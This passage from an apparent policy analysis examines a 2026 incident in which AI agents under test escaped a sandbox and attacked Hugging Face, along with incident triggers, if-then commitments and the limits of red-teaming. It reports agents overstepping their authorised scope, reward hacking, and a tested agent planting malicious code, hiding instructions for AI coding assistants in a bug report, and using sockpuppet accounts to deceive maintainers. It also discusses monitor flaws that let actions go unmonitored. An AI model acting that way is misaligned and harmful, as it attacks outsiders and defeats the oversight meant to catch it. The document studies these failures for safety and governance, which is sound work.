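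Birkland found that similar shocks lead to very different politics depending on who is organised. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, environmental groups pushed hard for new law, and Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Hurricanes do enormous damage, but few organised groups press for better preparation afterwards, and they tended to lead to less change. Nuclear power had organised groups on both sides, and an accident mostly gave them something new to argue about. AI in 2026 looks most like nuclear power. Many groups have proposals, while the Trump administration and the industry's lobbyists strongly oppose new rules, as Common Dreams noted in its coverage of the incident. Birkland's findings therefore suggest that the incident will draw a lot of attention and a long argument about what it meant, but that new law is far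 from certain.

Larger comparisons also suggest that disasters change law less often than the famous examples imply, and not always in the direction reformers want. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years in a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*. They found that countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters did not, in general, improve their policies for reducing disaster risk any more than the others did. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied mass shootings in the United States and found that a shooting raised the number of gun bills in that state's legislature by about 15% over the following year. Under Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75%, while under Democratic ones the researchers found no significant effect on enacted laws.

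### A rogue model or a weak sandbox?

Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, people were arguing about what the incident meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, described it as a wake-up call in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it "a quintessential warning shot". OpenAI was also using the term "warning shot" by late August.

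Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, objected to words like "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thinks they lead people to mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the system was carrying out its task with the access its makers had provided. She also considers sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. Bogen made a similar complaint about the language, noting that OpenAI had removed the safeguards and asked for hacking, and that the system did "the type of thing it was being tested to do" by a different route. She added that companies get decision-makers' attention when they talk about very advanced capabilities. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, blamed the people who designed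 the test and kept it running after the warning signs.

Much of this is right. The sandbox did have a route to the internet, and staff let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI's own explanation, reward hacking, is close to Khlaaf's. "Rogue" also suggests a model pursuing a purpose of its own, whereas these agents were trying to do well on a test.

The critics' account is weaker on what the task allowed. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of the agents acknowledged that doing so was out of bounds. Bogen spoke in the first week, when little was public, and her description of a contained experiment that someone noticed and caught turned out to be inaccurate. The attack lasted for days, and Hugging Face caught it first.

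Those alarmed by the incident are right that a capable system caused harm although no person had set out to misuse it. As Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the nonprofit AI Policy Network, said, "The AI itself was the attacker." That remains true even if the cause was a bad reward and a leaky sandbox. But the alarm can go too far, because the test conditions were far from normal use. The incident is better evidence about what happens inside AI companies than about the products they sell.

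The two readings lead to different first steps. Khlaaf's reading implies that companies should isolate dangerous tests as strictly as other high-risk industries do, and be held accountable when they don't. The alarmed reading adds that training has to change, and Wildeford also thinks governments need to see what companies are building and running internally well before a product launch. Neither side has much reason to oppose the other's measures. Their main disagreement is over whether a better sandbox would keep working as models improve. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while and that nobody can patch against everything a creative AI might try. Wildeford wants stronger containment too, but thinks people should prepare for even the best practices to fall short. Khlaaf could fairly reply that a physically disconnected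 computer leaves much less to patch.

Whether "rogue" is the right word matters less than either side implies. Even if Khlaaf is entirely right, the incident showed that a leading company was testing very capable agents behind weak barriers, which is a larger danger.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Before any of these events, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had asked people who doubted AI risk what would change their minds (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records at predicting world events. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, compared with 25% for a second group of 11 people who were worried about AI.

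The sceptics then said what they would believe if various things happened by 2030. One possibility was that METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. In that case the median sceptic would go up to 1.00%. Another was that an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. That would raise the estimate only to 0.25%. (This is the source of the 0.25% figure mentioned earlier, which belongs to a single disaster and not to an escalating series.)

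A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the probability of seeing the event in a future that ends in catastrophe, divided by the probability of seeing it in a future that does not. Multiplying the old odds of catastrophe by this ratio gives the new odds. For the METR finding, the probability rises from 0.10% (odds of 1 to 999) to 1.00% (1 to 99), so the ratio is 999 ÷ 99, or about 10. For the disaster, it rises from 0.10% to 0.25% (1 to 399), so the ratio is 999 ÷ 399, or about 2.5.

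It may help to imagine a million possible futures, of which the median sceptic expects 1,000 to end in catastrophe. The sceptics gave the METR finding a 1% chance, so it occurs in 10,000 futures, and 1% of those, or 100, are catastrophic. The finding therefore turns up in 10% of the catastrophic futures and about 1% of the others. The sceptics gave the single disaster a 3% chance. By the same steps, it turns up in 7.5% of the catastrophic futures and 3% of the others. (This mixes medians that may come from different people, so it illustrates the reasoning and doesn't describe any one sceptic.)

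On these numbers, a test result is much stronger evidence than 10,000 deaths. One sensible argument for this is that a terrible accident can happen while people remain firmly in charge, whereas an AI that evades shutdown would confirm a theory the sceptics had doubted. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views.

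But the comparison isn't a fair one. The 1.00% comes from a question on which participants spent about an hour, while the 0.25% comes from one that took them ten minutes or less. Two of the questions appeared in both forms, with nearly the same wording:

| If this happens by 2030 | Ten-minute forecast (ratio) | One-hour forecast (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.25% (2.5) | 1.00% (10) |
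| One AI disaster: over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.25% (2.5) | Not asked |
| Two escalating AI disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.32% (3.2) | 1.30% (13) |

The test result and the disasters move the median sceptic by similar amounts when the time spent is the same. The sceptics' answers to both questions rose about fourfold when they thought for longer, so the gap between 10 and 2.5 is probably due more to the length of the exercise than to any preference for laboratory evidence.

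These figures are not very solid, because they come from 11 people predicting their own reactions. Such predictions can be wrong. Few people in the worried group expected new policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Even a rise from 0.1% to 1% could matter to the sceptics, one of whom wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

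Other people's views also strongly influenced the sceptics. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for them was whether superforecasters as a group would come to put the risk at 5% or more. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if prominent AI alignment researchers halved theirs. This supports the idea that it matters who delivers a warning, although an AI company may be the wrong source for this audience.

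The July incident meets only part of the condition in the METR question. The agents acquired resources, including stolen credentials and another company's computers. But the condition also requires that AI can work out how to copy itself and resist being switched off, and OpenAI's staff were able to stop the runs once they decided to. A sceptic from the study could accept everything in the August reports and still give an estimate fairly close to 0.1%.

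## Should an incident trigger new safety measures, and can the trigger be set in advance?

Someone who still puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% might nonetheless want AI companies to contain their agents better. People can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the larger danger, which is part of the appeal of using incidents as the occasion for new measures. The argument goes roughly like this:

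1. An incident shows that a kind of failure is possible under real conditions.
2. It makes measures acceptable that had looked too costly or too speculative.
3. Attention fades quickly.
4. So people should draft the measures beforehand and adopt them when the incident comes.

An incident most strongly supports the claim that something is possible, because one case is enough to prove it. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. But a single case is little evidence of how often this will happen, and the conditions existed only in a company's internal tests.

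OpenAI's own behaviour supports the claim that developers can hold back available safety measures because they would lose too much usefulness. OpenAI says the access it gave its research sandboxes before July balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it. After 20 July it cut off outbound access for all of them, at least at first, and removed Artifactory from that environment entirely. It could have done both in June, but had judged that the loss of usefulness would be too great.

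The nearest example of fading attention is the espionage campaign of autumn 2025. Congress held a hearing in December and had moved on by the new year. Pandemic preparedness is a more expensive example. As a commenter recalled under Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for it, which was dropped before the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act, though smaller sums seem to have survived.

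All this supports having drafts ready, but it does not yet support a *trigger*, a condition agreed in advance that obliges someone to take a stated measure when it occurs. A trigger binds people before they have seen the event, so it is justified only if they would judge worse during an incident than beforehand. That seems likely, because someone with a half-finished test and an ambiguous alert has reasons to carry on. The 27 June decision to let the run continue may be an example.

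### Objections

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development dislike the idea of waiting for a warning shot. They find it callous to hope for a disaster and doubt that one would help. One of them imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients. Each hospital reports a different cause, perhaps a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, people recognise a warning only if somebody has already taught them what it would mean.

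The moral complaint doesn't apply to the argument above, which is for preparing for incidents, not wanting them. The point about confusion is more serious, because even with detailed logs at both companies, nine days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of whose agents had done it. But this is also a reason to base triggers on what an agent did. Engineers can check that, so the response doesn't have to wait for the public to understand what happened.

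Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that institutions respond well even to clear warnings. In early 2021 he urged people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. One test was whether governments would agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly to study it. Soares thought only a handful of researchers really wanted this work, whereas enormous economic forces push AI forward. He argued that if governments could not stop the research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, they would not manage the harder case of AI. By 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

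Commenters replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and that governments did better with the Y2K bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. One commenter listed conditions that seem to matter, including harm that arrives at a definite moment, danger to the decision-makers themselves, and existing options for a response. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

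COVID-19 is also an awkward test because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. It was a clear warning about pandemics but a much less clear one about gain-of-function experiments. The Y2K bug, by contrast, had a known cause, a known fix and a known date. A ready option is one of the few conditions on that list that anyone can arrange in advance, which favours early drafting. Soares may still be right that governments will not agree to anything as large as a worldwide halt. But a rule about when a company must stop a test is much smaller, and the company can adopt it without waiting for a government.

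Kokotajlo worried in 2020 that few systems will be capable enough to alarm people yet too weak to do irreversible harm. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong discussion, thought that catching a model plainly trying to subvert its security and escape would be a sufficient warning. But that warning might come too late, because a model able to do that could already have caused a catastrophe in another way.

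The July incident is some evidence against this. The agents broke into a well-defended company, but OpenAI could still stop them. Their abilities were also very uneven. They found unknown flaws in software but wrongly believed the scorer was reading their transcripts. Systems like that will probably produce more partly successful attempts. These offer little reassurance, because a system that was waiting for a better opportunity would produce no incident.

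People may also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. Investors could read the July attack as proof of how powerful agents are and put more money into them. Luca and colleagues found that Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings. A trigger set in advance helps a little, because whoever writes it has to name the danger and the remedy before anyone has an incident to exploit, though they can still name the wrong ones.

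Drafting rules before an incident only partly prevents hasty lawmaking. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Justice Department had already been asking for several of its surveillance powers for years. Having those proposals ready sped up the law's passage, but Congress was still narrowing it in 2015. A draft is probably worth having only if people outside the organisation that wrote it have had time to criticise it.

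### What should the condition be?

A usable trigger names an observable condition, the person who must act, the measure and a deadline. The condition causes most of the trouble.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for loss of control, in which a model acts outside what people have authorised and they can no longer prevent or restrain it. IST's *Q&A* (2026) favours steady monitoring over rushed intervention during a crisis. An incident moves from level 3 to level 4 when people can no longer reverse what is happening. IST also expects level 4 incidents to show signs such as concealment, actual harm and a system working against its own safeguards. The July incident had all three signs, which suggest level 4, but OpenAI could still shut the agents down, which suggests level 3 under the reversibility test that is meant to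 decide the level.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, which appeared three months before the attack, works out a set of conditions in much more detail. It asks when a country should involve others. A company deciding whether to stop a test would need lower thresholds, but the structure carries over. The paper selects eight criteria from 27 candidates and arranges them in a flowchart:

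| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI part of the causal chain? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Is the case in an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes none |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a dangerous model's weights leak, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene? | If so, escalate at once |
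| 4. Pattern | Does the case share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm in any one category severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Does containing or responding to its spread need other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage have consequences abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Could a severe harm that people narrowly averted happen in other systems? | If so, send an alert |

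The meaning of "recent" in the fourth row depends on the root cause. Two incidents that share a technical component belong together if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for similar uses and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice.

The paper measures irreversibility by *D*, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (all recoverable) to 1 (none). Responders estimate *D* for four things in turn: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the effects on society. If they have permanently lost control, *D* is 1 for everything after that. They start with the highest value that the first reports allow and revise it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. While the facts are uncertain, being able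 to act later has a value of its own, and responders can lose that ability by downgrading an incident too soon.

The paper tests the flowchart on ten documented cases, five of which escalate. One is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. In another, users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other three are psychological harm among chatbot users and two overlapping Russian influence operations, one of which planted propaganda online so that AI models would be trained on it.

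The flowchart produces alerts for two of the five cases. In the first, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens. In the second, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The flowchart discards the other three cases: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

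The flowchart works well for sudden, serious events in which the AI's role is easy to trace. It also gives a sensible result for Moltbook, where little harm occurred because the people who found the security hole reported it. It works badly for harm that accumulates. OpenAI had disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or suicidal thinking, but nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened anyway. Neither this case nor the Grok images reached the "severe" level in any category, because the scale suits tangible losses better than distress or humiliation. The paper acknowledges that its severity test is "essentially non-functional" for such harm. Both cases escalated because they crossed borders. The scale also makes no allowance for victims who are children.

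The test excludes the military case because it is military, which is inconsistent with a framework that excludes no field. By the paper's own estimate, the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten.

Access to evidence is a harder problem. Developers hold most of the logs and have the least reason to share them, while the people who could judge the harm cannot see them. No developer's systems gave any signal of the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found.

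The flowchart gives an uncertain answer for the July incident. The case escalates at once if OpenAI lacked a "confirmed ability" to shut the agents down. OpenAI could do so once it looked, but from 8 to 19 July it did not know that they had got out. If that still counts as control, the case would probably be grouped with the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta as a pattern, and might lead only to an alert because the harm was modest. The phrase needs a clearer definition because it is ambiguous in the most prominent case so far.

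The paper deliberately leaves intent out of its trigger, partly because responders can rarely establish it in time. The World Health Organization's rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether or not it was deliberate. Politicians, by contrast, reacted most strongly to the one attack that nobody had ordered. A fixed trigger would have required an international response to GTG-1002 as well, even though Washington quickly lost interest.

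### If-then commitments and how they have fared

An *if-then commitment* is triggered by what a model can do, so it can apply before the model has done any harm. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, no customer gets access until the company has shown that its filters stop such requests. Someone who thinks this ability is decades away can accept the promise because they don't expect it to restrict the company soon, and someone who expects the ability next year can accept it too.

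The July incident exposed a weakness in safety triggers tied to a given capability. Someone has to test the model for that capability, and the agents did their damage while OpenAI was running such a test, ExploitGym.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. A reader replying to the LessWrong post *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which welcomes their proposal, asked whether this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The question is fair because the commitment allows everything up to the threshold, so its safety depends on whether the developer can tell that the threshold is near.

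*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what people might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' values. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, so companies should pause as if they had made the promise. Much depends on whether the near cases count. A trigger as loose as "deceptive behaviour" leaves room to dispute whether each case qualifies, and a company under competitive pressure will usually decide that it doesn't. People in 2020 might also have set the threshold too low, since they had never seen these systems.

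Anthropic provides the clearest evidence on whether voluntary promises last. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a pause hurts a company most when rivals are close, which is also when a pledge is most useful. A company can always rewrite a promise it made only to itself, whereas rules that also bind its competitors would be harder to drop and would put it at less of a disadvantage.

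OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires much less. Staff pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Automated monitors read the models' chains of thought and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the company meets both 30-minute targets, a suspicious run should last about an hour after the monitors flag it.

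This reverses the default in June, when the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. But the rule depends on whether an alert is false, and the alert of 27 June was true. The responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. Someone with the same attitude could clear the next alert as known behaviour. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas the alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from tools that monitor its network and services. It is still developing a scale that sets the required response to each behaviour, and a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

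In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed that a safety case should come before a large training run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. A company has to justify a training run before starting it under this proposal, whereas a trigger lets it continue until a set condition is met. Requiring a safety case before training suits the July incident better than a rule about deployment would, because the agents picked up much of the behaviour in training and OpenAI never meant to release the main model. The evidence is hard to produce because the model doesn't exist before the run, so its developer has to argue from earlier models and from the strength of the containment. Somebody also needs the power to reject the argument.

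### One trigger, two alerts

Suppose that OpenAI had adopted this rule in the spring of 2026:

> If anyone finds that an agent under test has scanned, entered or changed a system its task does not allow it to touch, the on-call responder must stop the whole run within 30 minutes. Nobody may restart the run until a reviewer from outside the testing team has confirmed how the agent reached the system and that the route is closed.

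The condition clearly held on 27 June, because responders had traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. The rule would have ended that run about a week before it brought Artifactory down, and before 29 June, when agents first ran the plugins that gave them lasting control of the service. The reviewer would then have had to ask how the agents had got so far, which should have led to the two administrator accounts they had created the previous evening. OpenAI actually discovered the compromise on 5 July.

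On 5 July the rule would have changed less, because OpenAI took Artifactory offline that day anyway. It would have made more difference at the restart two days later. A hurried reviewer could have confirmed that the known route was closed, and the agents would still have escaped on 8 July through a flaw that nobody knew about. A more persistent reviewer might have noticed three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, and asked what was causing them.

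The rule would therefore have stopped the June run early, but it might not have protected Hugging Face. Changing the wording slightly to cover training as well as tests could have mattered more. The rule would then have applied around 26 May, when an internal team saw disallowed internet access, and the research model might have spent less of its training with a message board and internet access.

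OpenAI has published no figures on how often its alerts are false, so any estimate of the testing time lost to false alarms has to use invented numbers. If one alert in 50 is real and each pause lasts four hours, catching one real case means 49 needless pauses, which stop testing for 196 hours, or about eight days. After the July attack, OpenAI had to rebuild a whole computing cluster and shut down all work on a family of models, so losing eight days seems acceptable by comparison. If only one alert in 1,000 is real, the needless pauses add up to 3,996 hours, or more than five months, and the company should probably find a better alarm first.

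Many alerts would also be correct but minor. With tens of thousands of agents, a rule that stops the whole run whenever one of them tries to get past an access restriction could stop nearly every run. The company could instead end only that agent's session when the attempt fails, and stop the whole run when an attempt succeeds. This softer rule would still have triggered a full stop on 27 June, because the agents were already using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network.

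Staff who have paused for 49 false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the fiftieth without pausing. A company could at least require whoever dismisses an alarm to write down why, and have someone from another team check a sample of those reasons every month.

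## What can red teams find, and what do they miss?

A company that promises extra safeguards once a model gains a particular dangerous ability usually relies on a red team to find out when that happens. One red-team success, like an incident, proves that a model can do something. Showing that a model can't or won't do it is much harder.

A test published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows both what red teams can find and what they can miss. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to crack it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. These results establish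 that both models could do it under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but this is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### How an exercise works

AISI's exercise in late July 2026 went badly wrong, though its set-up was fairly ordinary. The testers began by defining the scope, meaning what the agents could attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

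Testers also choose what the agent can use and which safeguards to leave on. AISI gave its agents a live internet connection so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that block hacking (the developers' cyber classifiers), as OpenAI had done for ExploitGym. A test with the filters on measures only the product that customers get.

The same model can act differently each time it gets the same task, so testers repeat the exercise. AISI did 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks. A program can check whether an agent found the flag, but judging how the agent behaved along the way requires reviewing long transcripts. The testers then report to the developer, who fixes the fault and ideally lets them try again.

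What a red team finds depends partly on who does the testing. A developer's own team can start earliest and see the most. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-6 Astra source code and up to 64 helper agents, and the model broke out of a web browser's sandbox in 29 hours. The browser turned out to lack some of its normal protections, so Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the public version. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, got more modest results from its own set of challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Gooding reports both sets of results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* and warns against treating them as one measurement.

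A government institute can run the same test on rival companies' models and doesn't need their business, though it does need their cooperation. In two years of testing, AISI's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a statement from the government department that runs AISI. Because the testers succeeded every time, how long they took is a more useful result than whether they succeeded.

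Automated red teams replace human attackers with AI agents. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model simulates the user and the surrounding software, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript. This makes it practical to run thousands of attempts. But the attacking model may not try unusual approaches, and the scoring model may miss a new kind of failure.

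All these teams can test either the model, to learn what an agent will try, or the environment that holds it, to learn what would happen if the agent tried. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack its monitoring system, separately from their review of the Hugging Face incident. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. Testing the environment in this way is useful even when the models are behaving well.

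### When the test does the harm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July.

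AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst sequence lasted about a day and a half. An agent running on Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code as a fix for a crash. To get the code accepted, it emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. It also left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the change had approval.

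A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it contained malware. The agent denied this and planned to wait a few minutes before posting from a second account, so that the two posts wouldn't look coordinated. The second account then posted a review of the agent's code, and the first thanked it for the "independent verification", according to Willison's account of AISI's technical report. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code.

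The other cases were less dramatic. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the attack didn't work.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped its sandbox. It had not told them what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents did similar things in some runs with a correct prompt. Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

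AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert. In Irregular's tests, a model broke into a real website. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them, and the made-up target of one challenge happened to share its name with the real site. The attack on Hugging Face also began as a test of dangerous abilities, so red-team exercises have repeatedly caused the kind of intrusion that testers were trying to warn about.

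AISI began its exercise four days after OpenAI announced its own part in the Hugging Face attack. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suspects that AISI's main regret is not having changed its methods immediately. He wants live monitoring of every test and a way to stop the agent. He also rightly considers the actual harm negligible, though it could have been much worse with a less careful maintainer.

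AISI promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but a misconfigured router in that network initially gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Although the mistake could not expose outsiders this time, it shows that careful testers can still misconfigure their tests.

### The Astra simulations

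AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release to see whether it would attack outsiders, as the agents in July had. This time everything was simulated. Other AI models made up the responses to Astra's tool calls, so Astra could not reach a real network.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

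AISI measured the 29.2% rate with the cyber classifiers switched off, on hard challenges where earlier attempts had failed, so it is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for a customer. The instructions also made a large difference. In figures AISI supplied for Astra's launch, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they clearly forbade it.

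OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra much better at staying within bounds.

AISI found earlier incidents a valuable guide to what to look for. It calls spotting failures not seen in any previous model an "urgent and open technical question". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pre-release testing in general, which covers the failures that somebody has anticipated.

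### How many runs are enough?

If every run has the same chance *p* of going wrong and no run affects another, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In AISI's July exercise, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, so *p* is about 8.2%. The chance that 10 runs all go well is then (112/122)¹⁰, or about 43%. A team that ran the exercise only ten times could therefore have seen no problems and honestly reported that the agents had behaved.

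The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs that went wrong | Rate | Chance that 10 runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% observed | Unknown |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

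A clean record can occur even when the true failure rate is fairly high. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. For the five other models together, the true rate could be as high as 3/44, or about 7%.

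After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 for one model in one scenario. A rate of one in 1,000 isn't very low for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, because 20,000 agents would produce about 20 failures.

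Serious failures can be rare. Anthropic searched its old tests and found three incidents in 141,006 runs, according to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. If each incident took up one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would miss all three about 98% of the time. The rate was presumably much higher among the runs that had internet access by mistake, which is a good reason to test the environment as well.

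The assumption that runs don't affect each other was also false in AISI's case, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The 8.2% is therefore a rough figure, and testing agents one at a time reveals little about what hundreds of them will do together.

### When models recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it, more test runs will measure its behavior in tests more precisely but may reveal nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

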